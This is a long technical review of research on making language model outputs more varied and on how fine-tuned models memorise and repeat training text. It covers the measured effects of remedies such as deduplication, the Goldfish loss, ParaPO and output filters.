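Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety of direct prompting. By the embedding measure, a plain list with no probabilities achieved 59% to 89% of that gain. Human raters saw more benefit from the probabilities than that measure showed, at least for poems and stories. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking for a list. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that asking for all the answers in one response gave more variety than asking for one or two at a time.

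Variety increased 1.5 to 2 times as much in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as in their smaller versions. The basic method lowered an AI judge's quality scores by 4.3 points in the small models and 2.7 in the large ones. Having the model reason first, or spreading the lists over several turns, avoided most of this loss and raised quality in the large models. Very long lists also reduced quality, so the tests used five answers at a time.

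The dialogue test simulated people being asked to donate to charity. At each turn, the model proposed several replies and software chose one. The simulated donations were closer to those of real participants than donations simulated with direct prompting were, and GPT-4.1 matched a smaller model fine-tuned on real conversations. Its language was still more complex than people's. On open questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state", the method gave a wider and more even spread of answers without reducing accuracy.

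In one comparison, Verbalized Sampling recovered about 67% of the base model's variety. This is hard to reconcile with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes made at generation time can't fix the loss. Their evidence came from suppressing the model's written reasoning, which is only one such change.

### Describing a choice and making one

Jang, Kim and Lee's findings seem at first to contradict these results. When they asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, it gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. When they asked for an uneven split, such as 70/30, it gave one answer at least 98% of the time. Swapping the two percentages changed its answer, so the model was using the instruction, but only to pick the likelier option.

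They then compared ten prompts, measuring error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. Eight prompts asked for one answer per call, some with examples, step-by-step reasoning or warnings about bias. Their average errors ranged from 43% to 52%. The other two asked the model for a list of sample answers or a table of probabilities, and the error fell to 3%.

The two papers are compatible because in Verbalized Sampling the model only describes the options, and software chooses among them at random. When Jang and colleagues shortened the list to a single answer, the collapse returned in full. With five answers the error was at most 20% on every task, and with 20 it was at most 8%.

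Repeated calls also produced the items in almost the same order, so an application that always took the first one would bring the collapse back.

Newer models vary in how badly they collapse. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls. All five additional models that Jang and colleagues tested could produce accurate lists.

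Asking a model for a distribution can produce many more answers than asking for one answer repeatedly, but their proportions may still be wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests for a single travel destination produced two different places, while one request for a distribution produced about 35. The comparison used the model's own distribution as its standard, so it doesn't show how often real travellers would choose each place.

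### What this means for simulated surveys

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask a question, and repeat this with many descriptions to estimate public opinion. Jang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using 100 personas defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The error against the real results was 46%. Asking once for the whole population's answers, without personas, reduced the error to 22%.

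In a repeated test, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of persona–question pairs. Real people who share all six characteristics disagree with one another, even though each person would usually give the same answer if asked twice. If 60% of such a group support a policy and the model answers "support" for every member, the simulated survey will show 100% support. Adding more simulated people of the same kind makes the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

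Choosing personas to match each question's actual respondents didn't reduce the error. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed the spread of answers from two DPO models fine-tuned on survey data, though it didn't test temperatures above 1.

Describing the population is therefore better when a researcher needs only totals, but its 22% error is still large, and nobody can check the error for a population that hasn't been surveyed. The method also produces no individual respondents, which simulations of interacting people require. To simulate individuals, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the persona's position in the prompt. This reduced the error from 46% to 36% at no extra cost. It also brought the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real one,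 which suggests that the added variety was more than noise.

### When each call must give one answer

An application can hide the list from the user and show only one item, but the model must still generate the rest. This takes a lot of computation for long stories, and it is impossible if each call must return exactly one answer. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) avoids the need for a list by prompting the model to write a random string of characters and use it to choose its answer.

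A common approach was to add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. The codes for "k7Q" are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. With five options numbered 0 to 4, the remainder is 3, so the model gives option 3.

The string doesn't have to be perfectly random, because small biases tend to cancel out. Suppose each character has a 60% chance of having an odd code, independently of the others. The sum of five such codes is odd 50.02% of the time. The characters in real strings are less independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove that the choice still gets closer to 50/50 as the string gets longer, provided no character is too predictable.

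With this prompt, DeepSeek-R1 came close to a true random-number generator on simple choices. On real users' requests from NoveltyBench, the number of distinct answers out of eight rose from 3.39 to 5.25, and its combined score for variety and quality also rose.

Jang and colleagues argued that reasoning steps can't fix the problem, because any random number the model picks along the way is biased too. They had GPT-4o name one number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. The numbers clustered, and on two of the five tasks the model mostly didn't use them. But Misaki and Akiba's method also worked on GPT-4o, so Jang and colleagues' general claim is too strong. The method uses a string, which has many characters to average over, instead of a single number.

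The method often fails on models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters, which may get the arithmetic wrong. Larger models sometimes use only the first character of the string they generate, which brings the bias back if their strings tend to start the same way. When the options are known in advance, it is simpler to let ordinary software choose.

### The chat format narrows answers too

Chat models receive each request inside a template, a set of markers showing where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five fine-tuned models the same requests with and without the template. Answers were more varied without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, removing the template doubled the mean embedding distance between Llama 3 8B's answers, from 0.19 to 0.38. Even plain labels for the user and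 assistant reduced variety, and raising the temperature had less effect with the template in place.

With the template still in place, asking the model to be creative restored the lost variety on only a few tasks, and it made book recommendations less varied.

Removing the template can also make a model perform worse on some tasks. A small Llama model fine-tuned with the template scored 39% on GSM8K mathematics problems with it and 24% without it. Its score for following checkable instructions fell from 31% to 16%, though its programming score rose. Removing the template therefore suits brainstorming better than tasks with strict requirements. Only people who control the model's raw input can remove it.

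### Help from the base model

If the base model is available, software can consult it while the fine-tuned model writes. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call their version conformative decoding. At each step, nucleus sampling first selects the tokens that the tuned model finds plausible. The software then combines the two models' probabilities for those tokens:

p(new) ∝ p(tuned)^γ × p(base)^(1 − γ)

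With γ at 0.5, both models have equal weight. If the tuned model gives "lighthouse" 90% and "farm" 10%, while the base model gives them 40% and 60%, the combined probability of "lighthouse" is 71%. (The paper says that a higher γ adds variety, but in its formula a higher γ gives the tuned model more weight.)

Peeperkorn and colleagues tested five models on story prompts. In four of them, stories for the same prompt became modestly more varied, with no loss on the automatic measure of quality. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no such gain, and its wording became less varied. The initial selection partly explains these limited results. If the tuned model gives "lighthouse" a probability of 99.85%, no other token passes the selection, so the base model has no alternative to make more likely.

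In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the base model write some of the words. In their best version, the tuned model handles punctuation and formatting, and the base model takes over elsewhere when it gives no single next word a high probability, since several continuations are then plausible. Four expert raters found the combined output more varied than the tuned model's in 79% of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 64% on real users' conversations, and rated its quality higher on both.

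The combination tends to stop in the middle of an answer when it is pushed too far towards variety. Software can detect these short outputs and start again. Both methods also require running two models at once, and neither works with a commercial model whose base version the company keeps private.

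## When does a fine-tuned model repeat text word for word?

A fine-tuned model can repeat its fine-tuning data, text it memorised during pretraining, or the user's own prompt. It memorises fine-tuning data mainly when the same wording appears many times, and much of this memorisation can happen before the usual measures of progress reach their best values. Instruction tuning makes repetition of pretraining text rare, but later fine-tuning can bring it back. Repetition of the prompt, at least in small models, comes mostly from internal components that copy earlier text.

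### Repeated passes over a small dataset

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss on each training passage, and a low enough loss means exact repetition. Let L be the average loss per token, which is the average of −ln p over the correct tokens. The chance that the model writes an n-token passage exactly, when sampling at temperature 1, is

e^(−nL)

If a model's average loss on a 50-token passage is 0.5 per token, its chance of generating the passage word for word is about 1 in 72 billion. If further training passes bring the loss down to 0.01, the chance is 61%.

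Greedy decoding needs even less, because the correct token only has to be the most likely one at each step. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned the base version of Olmo 3 7B on long worked solutions and kept the number of training updates at 51,200, so more epochs meant fewer examples. The fourth column below is a rough calculation from their figures that treats mistakes as independent. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true chances are probably higher.

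| Epochs | Examples | Training tokens predicted correctly | Chance of 20 correct in a row | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 3% | 27.6% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 20% | 36.5% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 67% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 99% or more | 38.8% |

This model memorised its examples but still got better at new mathematics and science problems. Some of the gain came from learning to finish its answers, which it did in 24% of attempts after one epoch and 89% after 32. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored best after eight epochs, at 29%, and fell to 12% after 128. Near-total memorisation can therefore be acceptable in a model that solves problems, but a model trained this way to write stories could recite the ones it was trained on.

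Real documents are awkward for testing this because they may have been in the model's pretraining data. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, had GPT-4o write 1,500 documents about 100 invented events. They mixed these documents into ordinary web text at about 5% and fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the mixture. Before fine-tuning, the models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of almost none of the documents. The exact-match rate on the training documents rose with the number of epochs, until the strongest models could complete all of them. The rate stayed near zero throughout on documents left out of fine-tuning.

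Predictions on the held-out documents also improved during the first few hundred steps, and complete memorisation came well after this useful period. When the share of invented documents was raised to 50% or 100%, the useful period disappeared and the models seemed only to memorise. Memorising the wording was also a poor way to learn the facts. The models fitted a small set of structured outlines of the events almost at once, but this training improved their answers to questions about the events less than training on the varied documents did. The outlines were both fewer and more uniform than the documents, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

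Slack and Al Moubayed found that much memorisation happens earlier than this. They fine-tuned eight models for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples from each dataset. New memorisation was heaviest in the first few epochs, often well before the models reached their best validation perplexity or task scores. A developer who stops at the best validation score, as is standard, will therefore already have a model that repeats some of its training data. The two studies are compatible because Slack and Al Moubayed required only 20 matching tokens to count text as memorised and did not dilute the training data with web text.

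Larger models memorised a larger share of passages, averaging 12.2% for Pythia 2.8B, 21.8% for Pythia 12B and 25.7% for Llama 3 70B. Medical phrases, questions and names were most at risk, while phrases from reviews and financial text were among the least. Slack and Al Moubayed suspect this is because the riskier text is more formulaic.

Passages also gave a warning before the model could recite them. In the epoch before a passage became fully memorised, its n-gram overlap with the model's output was usually well above that of passages the model never memorised. (Stopping training when this overlap gets too high is one of the remedies in the next section.)

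### How many repeats does it take?

Whether a model repeats text word for word depends on how many copies the fine-tuning set contains, as well as on the number of epochs. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set, each between 1 and 50 times, and trained four small models for three epochs. Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B could recall at least half of the strings that appeared ten times. Gemma 3 1B reached that level only at 50 copies, and VaultGemma 1B never reached it. VaultGemma was pretrained with a formal privacy guarantee, which may have reduced its recall, but the comparison can't separate that effect from other differences between the models.

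*Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, concludes that word-for-word memorisation needs substantial repetition. When a model seems to have memorised something it saw only once, it has often rebuilt text that follows a template or common pattern.

However, repetition in training doesn't reliably predict on its own whether a model will reproduce a text, because the prompt also matters. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the company's open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions. In 64 of the records, the response also had to include a made-up customer's four-digit code. Some training runs showed the code in the prompt and others blanked it out. After training, the researchers hid the code and checked where the model ranked it among all 10,000 possibilities.

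The typical code ranked first after 16 appearances when the training prompts left it out. When the prompts included it, the typical code still ranked below about 4,350th place after 64 appearances, barely better than chance. The model had instead learned to copy the code from the prompt, and when given a prompt with a different code, it repeated that one every time. A training example that pairs "Write a story" with a finished story is probably closer to the case where the code was left out, since the model can work out almost none of the wording from the prompt.

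A code's rank also depended on when it appeared in training. In one test, each code appeared eight times, all within the same fifth of the training run. The effect of timing depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. With a constant learning rate, the typical code ranked about 780th if it appeared in the first fifth of training, 23rd if in the middle fifth and first if in the last. When the learning rate shrank towards the end of training, as is common, the order reversed, and the typical code from the last fifth ranked only about 4,000th.

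A code's rank also depended on how often other codes were repeated. Codes that appeared four times typically ranked about 970th when every code appeared four times, but first when the dataset also included codes that appeared more often. Developers therefore can't treat a fixed number of copies as a safe limit.

### Can developers predict what a model will memorise?

Researchers can predict much of the word-for-word repetition of ordinary documents before fine-tuning starts. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models for one epoch on a million passages from each of six sources. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly, and excluded those that the base model could already complete. For Pythia 1.4B, the memorisation rate ranged from 0.015%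 of web passages to 4.6% of emails.

Their forecast uses three kinds of information:

- how far ordinary compression software can shrink the passage;
- how surprising the base model finds it;
- how strongly the base model responds to training on it, including how much a single trial update lowers the loss.

A classifier learns from one completed fine-tuning run how these features relate to memorisation. It can then score new passages using only the base model. In most tests, it gave a memorised passage a higher risk score than an unmemorised one at least 90% of the time.

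That figure can hide large differences in practical use. The table shows how many of the memorised passages had risk scores in the top 1%, with the range across the three models.

| Source of passages | Memorised passages found in the riskiest 1% |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 92–99% |
| Books | 85–98% |
| Mathematics pages | 70–74% |
| Computer code | 27–33% |
| Chatbot conversations | 6.5–9% |

The result for conversations is low partly because the models memorised about 4% of those passages, so even a perfect forecast could have placed only about a quarter of the memorised ones in the top 1%. But the result was well below that limit. Passages are hard to flag if a single trial update barely lowers their loss, and these made up 21–26% of the memorised conversation passages, compared with 1–10% for web pages, books, mathematics and code.

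The flagged passages seem to be the ones the model is most likely to memorise. When Borkar and colleagues removed the riskiest 10% of the code passages and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B again, its memorisation rate fell from 3.72% to 1.87%. Removing a random 10% lowered it only to 3.65%.

Their analysis also suggests that repetition is the main cause. They compared memorised passages with others that were equally easy for the base model to learn, and the memorised ones usually shared far more 8-grams with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematics passages, the median count was about 4,700 for memorised passages and 35 for the others. Removing exact duplicates from a dataset would leave much of this shared wording in place.

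A developer needs at least one completed run to train the classifier, though that run can use a different model or type of text. A classifier trained on a 0.5-billion-parameter model worked well for a 14-billion-parameter model on web pages. It worked much less well on conversations, and Borkar and colleagues did not test instruction tuning or RLHF, so its predictions are weakest or untested for the kinds of data that turn a base model into an assistant.

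### The return of text from pretraining

A fine-tuned model can repeat text word for word even if that text wasn't in its fine-tuning data, because the base model stored parts of widely copied texts during pretraining. Instruction tuning makes the model much less likely to repeat those passages, but the weights still contain them.

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B on nine books from Project Gutenberg. They scored the overlap between each model's words and the book's from 0 to 1. The base model's median score for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* was 1, while the instruction-tuned model scored close to zero on all nine books. After a little further fine-tuning on other books, the instruction-tuned model's score for *Alice* rose to about 0.9.

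Scores also rose for four other books, but not for the remaining four. Project Gutenberg added two of those after the model's training data ended, and the other two were obscure. The same fine-tuning did not improve the base model's recall. These results suggest that the extra training restored access to stored text and taught the model nothing new about the books.

Ma and colleagues also found that the restoring step changed only about 0.15% of the weights by more than their original size. This fits the idea of a thin layer of suppression, but it is weak evidence on its own because brief fine-tuning usually makes small changes, whatever its purpose.

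Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found a similar effect with 81 books still in copyright. They measured coverage, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced somewhere in its outputs in matching runs of at least five words. GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4% before further fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on other books, coverage reached 85–90% for some books. Average coverage after fine-tuning, across all the books and three commercial models, was 35% in one set of experiments and 49% in another.

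These percentages come from many outputs pooled together, so they don't mean that a model wrote out most of a book in one go. Between 77% and 90% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words. But some single copied passages were more than 460 words long, and more than two-thirds of one novel's text appeared in runs of over 50 words.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose base version is public. Coverage was 92% in the base model, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after instruction tuning, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after further fine-tuning. The new fine-tuning data did not contain the tested books, so instruction tuning must have suppressed the text without erasing it from the weights.

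Fine-tuning on simple machine-written stories brought back very little memorised text, though Liu and colleagues checked this on only one book. A developer whose examples all come from another model may therefore face less risk than one who uses published fiction. Neither study rules out a more lasting fix, such as ParaPO, which trains a model to prefer a paraphrase to the memorised original.

### Why a model echoes the prompt

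Okulska and colleagues tested two explanations for why a model answers by repeating the prompt. The prompt may resemble something in the training data, or internal copying components called induction heads may be responsible. Induction heads search the text so far for an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. For example, if a prompt includes "the keeper polished the brass lamp" and the model has just written "the keeper", an induction head finds "keeper" in the prompt and raises the probability of "polished". Each copied word then makes the next one easier to copy.

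The evidence for leaked training data was modest. Okulska and colleagues searched the public instruction data of two model families for the first five words of each prompt. They found matches in OLMo's data for 33% of the prompts that caused echoes and 9% of those that did not, and in SmolLM's data for 26% and 18%. A five-word match does not show that a model has memorised a text, and most echoed prompts had no match.

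The copying explanation had more support. Disabling the induction heads nearly eliminated echoes. The researchers also took prompts that had not caused echoes and forced each answer to begin with the prompt's first few tokens. With five forced tokens, Gemma 3n and Qwen3.5 4B then copied at least 40% of the prompt in about four out of ten attempts. OLMo 2 1B did so in only 8% of attempts, so some models stop copying more easily than others.

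These experiments explain how an echo continues better than they explain how it starts. Familiar wording may help trigger the first few copied words. Many of the test prompts also gave the model little to respond to. The researchers had made them by feeding a model its own replies ten times in a row, so the prompts often read like an assistant's answer and contained no request.

Echoing usually became more common at lower temperatures, so random sampling alone doesn't explain it. On one set of prompts, SmolLM2 echoed 2.3% of the time at temperature 1 and 12.5% at temperature 0. The study used prompts chosen because they were likely to cause echoes, so these rates don't measure how often users would see the problem. It also covered only small models and short exchanges in English.

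### When repetition is correct

Exact repetition is often what the user wants. Someone who requests the opening line of a famous novel needs the author's words, and a customer who gives an order number expects to see the same number in the reply. The OpenAI experiment with visible codes trained this kind of copying. Disabling a model's induction heads is therefore a good way to study repetition, but using it to prevent repetition could also stop the copying that users need.

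Some wording is also so standard that changing it would be a mistake. A legal notice may need a set formula, and many programs begin with the same few lines that load common libraries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the idiom "the cat's out of the bag" as an example of a short phrase that models memorise. A writer who had never seen the training data could produce any of these, so a match with that data proves little about their source.

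An exact-match test counts requested quotations and widely used wording as copying. To separate these from parroting, a developer has to check whether the user asked for the original wording, whether the same words are common in unrelated sources, and how long the match is. A 20-token match in a software licence is probably harmless, but a much shorter match can be a serious leak if it contains a phone number.

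## What reduces word-for-word repetition?

Developers can greatly reduce how much text a model memorises by removing repeated and high-risk passages before fine-tuning, or by changing the training loss. Remedies applied after training mostly make the model less likely to output text it still stores. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and several are weak against near-copies.

### Removing duplicates

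The early evidence comes from removing repeated passages from pretraining data. In 2022, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that this made word-for-word repetition about ten times rarer, as *Merlin* (2026) recounts. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes another 2022 study, in which Kandpal and colleagues greatly reduced the risk of leaking private text by retraining models on data without duplicates.

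Deduplication tools often look for exact matches of at least 50 tokens, so they can miss a passage that appears ten times with small differences. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such near-copies add to memorisation by planting 100-token passages in the training data of four small models. A near-copy with ten tokens replaced added 60% to 65% as much memorisation as an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it still added 13% to 19% as much.

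Shared wording mattered far more than shared meaning, so thoroughly rewriting the extra copies should help. But a developer has to find them first, and there can be many. In SlimPajama, a public dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, passages with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-copies with about 10% of their tokens changed.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) had earlier tested near-copies in fine-tuning data in *Mosaic Memory*. They inserted ten versions of a passage into each of 100 books, then checked whether the fine-tuned model's predictions revealed which passages it had seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the check scored 0.90 for exact copies, 0.87 when four tokens in each version differed, and 0.59 for a single copy. Four evenly spaced changes are enough to get past a 50-token filter. Detecting traces of a passage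 is easier than getting the model to recite it, but the 2026 paper found that near-copies had a similar effect on recitation.

### Screening out risky passages

The forecast by Borkar and colleagues can find risky passages that deduplication misses. They tested removing the riskiest passages before fine-tuning Qwen2.5 1.5B on code and four other kinds of text. The table shows the share of passages the model memorised.

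| Source of passages | Nothing removed | Riskiest 1% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.039% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | 0.072% | 0.003% | 0% |
| Mathematics pages | 0.86% | 0.45% | 0.01% |
| Computer code | 3.72% | 3.04% | 1.87% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87% | 4.32% | 2.90% |

Removing 10% of the data had little effect on performance, raising perplexity on new text from the same source by at most 1.6% and changing scores on five general benchmarks by at most 1.7 points.

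Screening worked least well on conversations, where the forecast was also weakest. For code, it reduced memorisation less than the forecast's accuracy would suggest. In a separate test of the same model, the riskiest 10% of code passages included 86% of the memorised ones, so removing them should have left a rate of about 0.6%, but the rate was 1.87%. The model may have memorised other passages in their place, or the two tests may have counted passages differently.

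### Stopping early and penalising confidence

Slack and Al Moubayed tested two remedies applied during fine-tuning. Both rely on the finding that a passage's n-gram overlap with the model's output usually rises before the model can recite the passage. The simpler one is to stop training when the average overlap score on the fine-tuning data exceeds 20 out of 100.

The other remedy adds a penalty to the loss when the fine-tuned model becomes much more confident about a run of words than the original model was:

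penalty = λ × Σ max(0, p(tuned) − p(original) − τ)²

Here p is the probability of the whole n-gram, τ is the increase allowed without penalty, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the original model gives a phrase a probability of 5%. If the tuned model gives it 14%, there is no penalty. At 60%, the increase exceeds τ by 0.45 and the penalty is about 0.2λ. The method takes extra compute because the original model has to run alongside the one in training.

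The table gives averages over six models and three kinds of task. It includes a third remedy, the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of training.

| Remedy | Passages memorised | Task performance lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.44% | – |
| Stopping at a score of 20 | 8.29% | 7.80 points |
| N-gram penalty | 5.45% | 4.95 points |
| Goldfish loss | 6.05% | 5.18 points |

The penalty reduced memorisation by 70% compared with no remedy. The paper reports a reduction of about 40% compared with early stopping, but the averages in its table give 34% for the same comparison. Early stopping lowered performance by nearly eight points, which could rule it out for many uses, although Slack and Al Moubayed describe the loss as low. The points combine different measures, such as accuracy and summary quality, so they are only a rough guide.

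### Leaving tokens out of the loss

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Goldfish loss. The model still receives every token of a training passage as input, but the loss ignores its predictions for some of them, such as one in four. To repeat the passage later, the model has to produce tokens that the passage never trained it to predict, and one wrong token usually makes the rest of the text diverge from the original.

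Small gaps add up over a long passage. Suppose a model gives each memorised token a probability of 99.9%. It would then recite 256 tokens correctly 77% of the time. If the loss had skipped a third of the tokens and the model gave those a probability of 95%, the chance would be

0.999^(256 × 2/3) × 0.95^(256/3) ≈ 1%

For a 16-token passage, though, the chance falls only from 98% to 75%, so the method does little to protect something as short as a phone number.

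The tokens left out of the loss must be the same every time a passage appears. If they changed at random, the model would eventually learn every token in the passage. Hans and colleagues therefore choose them based on the 13 tokens before each position, so the same wording always has the same gaps. Slack and Al Moubayed say they choose the tokens at random. If their selection changed between epochs, the table understates how well the method can work.

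In the hardest test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the Goldfish loss. The two losses gave about the same benchmark scores in a separate pretraining test, but if the loss skips a quarter of the tokens, the model needs a third more text to learn from the same number of tokens. The method also doesn't guarantee that training text can't be recovered. A search through many possible continuations recovered more text when the loss skipped fewer tokens, and outsiders could still often tell which articles the model had trained on.

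The largest test used Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) reports that pretraining skipped only 2% of tokens. The developers planted passages from Project Gutenberg books up to 128 times each, then prompted the finished models with the start of each passage. They measured copying with Rouge-L, the share of the original that the output reproduces in the same order, with gaps allowed. The average score was about 0.18 regardless of how often a passage had appeared, the same as for books the models had never seen.

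A low copying score can also mean that the output is bad. With greedy decoding, Apertus often fell into loops, and looping text overlaps little with any book. The developers warn that the resulting low score could be mistaken for successful protection. They therefore repeated the test with random sampling, which made the vocabulary nearly as varied as in the real books. The copying score stayed at about 0.18.

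Apertus has no counterpart trained with the ordinary loss, so these results don't show how much the Goldfish loss contributed. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) makes that comparison in smaller training runs. After 128 repetitions of each passage in training, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss had a Rouge-L above 0.95 on most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4 and scored about as well on benchmarks.

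Near-copies are a problem here too. Of 10,672 planted passages, Apertus largely reproduced 22, all from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which also appear widely on the web. During training, whether the loss skipped a token depended on the previous 50 tokens, and the planted books had a line break about every 21 tokens. A web copy with different line breaks would therefore have different tokens skipped, and the model could learn from one copy the tokens skipped in the other. Hans and colleagues recommend standardising the text before choosing which tokens to skip, which should prevent some of these mismatches.

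### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only remedy here with a mathematical guarantee about what a model can reveal. It limits how much any single training example can affect the model, usually by capping each example's influence and adding random noise. In the simplest form of the guarantee, including an example can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

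The differential privacy guarantee weakens when a document is repeated. At ε = 1, one copy can change a probability by a factor of up to about 2.7, but ten copies could change it by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Differentially private training also takes more computation and produces worse models. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that, for that reason, no leading large language model used it at the time.

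### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

ParaPO acts on text that a model has already memorised. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) gave a model the openings of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages it continued most accurately. They had another model paraphrase each passage, then trained the first model with DPO, using the paraphrase as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one.

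They applied the method to Tulu 3 8B, an instruction-tuned model. The table's web and book columns show how often the model reproduced at least half of a passage's continuation. The creative-writing column shows the share of 11-word sequences that also appear in a large collection of training text. IFEval tests whether the model follows checkable instructions, and AlpacaEval2 compares answers to general requests.

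| Version | Web | Books | Creative writing | Quotations recalled on request | IFEval | AlpacaEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
| With ParaPO | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 74.3 | 32.6 |
| With a switch, copying allowed | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 76.2 | 34.8 |
| With a switch, copying discouraged | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 71.9 | 23.9 |

Instruction tuning reduced copying of books from 16.0 to 1.2, and ParaPO then eliminated it. ParaPO also reduced copying in creative writing from 8.7 to 5.5, which is more useful evidence because nobody had prompted the model with a known text. General answers were almost as good as before. The main loss was that the model could no longer recite most of the famous passages users asked for.

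The last two rows come from a version that was also trained on ordinary preference data and learned to follow a line in the system prompt saying whether copying was allowed. Allowing copying restored the quotations but also nearly all of the overlap in creative writing. Discouraging it reduced copying but made general answers much worse, so the added instruction doesn't remove the trade-off.

ParaPO has a wider effect than unlearning, which trains a model to forget a chosen set of texts. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, two unlearning methods almost eliminated copying from the targeted books but barely changed copying in creative writing. ParaPO reduced copying in both. The share of five-word matches hardly changed, so ParaPO mainly shortened the copied passages.

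### Editing the weights

A developer who knows exactly which passage a model recites may be able to stop it by changing a few of the model's weights. Part of each layer in a language model adds up the contributions of thousands of neurons. Each neuron contributes a fixed output vector multiplied by an activation that depends on the text so far. The output vector makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Switching a neuron off removes its whole contribution. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, instead change the neuron's output vector to make the memorised token less likely, while altering its effect on other tokens as little as possible.

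They tested the method on 634 passages that OLMo-7B could reproduce closely, making 21 attempts to recover each passage after editing. With up to five vector updates per passage, 24.45% of the passages remained recoverable, and with twenty updates, 2.05% did. REVS, an earlier editing method, left 32.02% recoverable after about 376 updates. Testing with greedy decoding alone would have understated the five-update figure as 14.51%.

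These edits can damage the model's other predictions. With five updates, the model got 19% of its previously correct predictions wrong in other contexts that needed the same tokens, compared with 4% for REVS. With 20 updates, it got 53% wrong. The damage also grows as more passages are edited. After edits for 50 passages at five updates each, perplexity on ordinary text had risen by only 1.3 from 16.6, but after 100 passages it had risen by an average of 53. REVS also left fewer passages recoverable on the three other models tested. Output vector editing therefore looks suitable for a few known passages at most.

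Other recent methods do not change the original weights. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) adds a layer that compresses the model's internal signals just before it predicts each token. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, correct those signals only at positions where the model shows signs of reciting memorized text. They report results comparable to those of strong alternatives, with 10 to 100 times less computation than methods based on further optimisation.

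### Blocking copies at the output

As a model writes, an output filter compares the text with the training data and blocks any match. Ippolito and colleagues built a fast one that checks every run of ten tokens and forces the model to choose a different token whenever a run would match. It prevents every exact copy of the passages it checks against.

But a 100-token passage with every tenth token changed contains no intact run of ten, although 90% of it is the same. The filter tends to produce this kind of text, because the next most likely token after a blocked one is often a trivial variant, with different spacing, punctuation or spelling, and the model then continues the memorised passage. Ippolito and colleagues found that the filter made outputs less similar to the training text overall, but some were still copies by any ordinary standard. Even without a filter, counting near-copies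 as well as exact ones as much as doubled the amount of memorised text they found.

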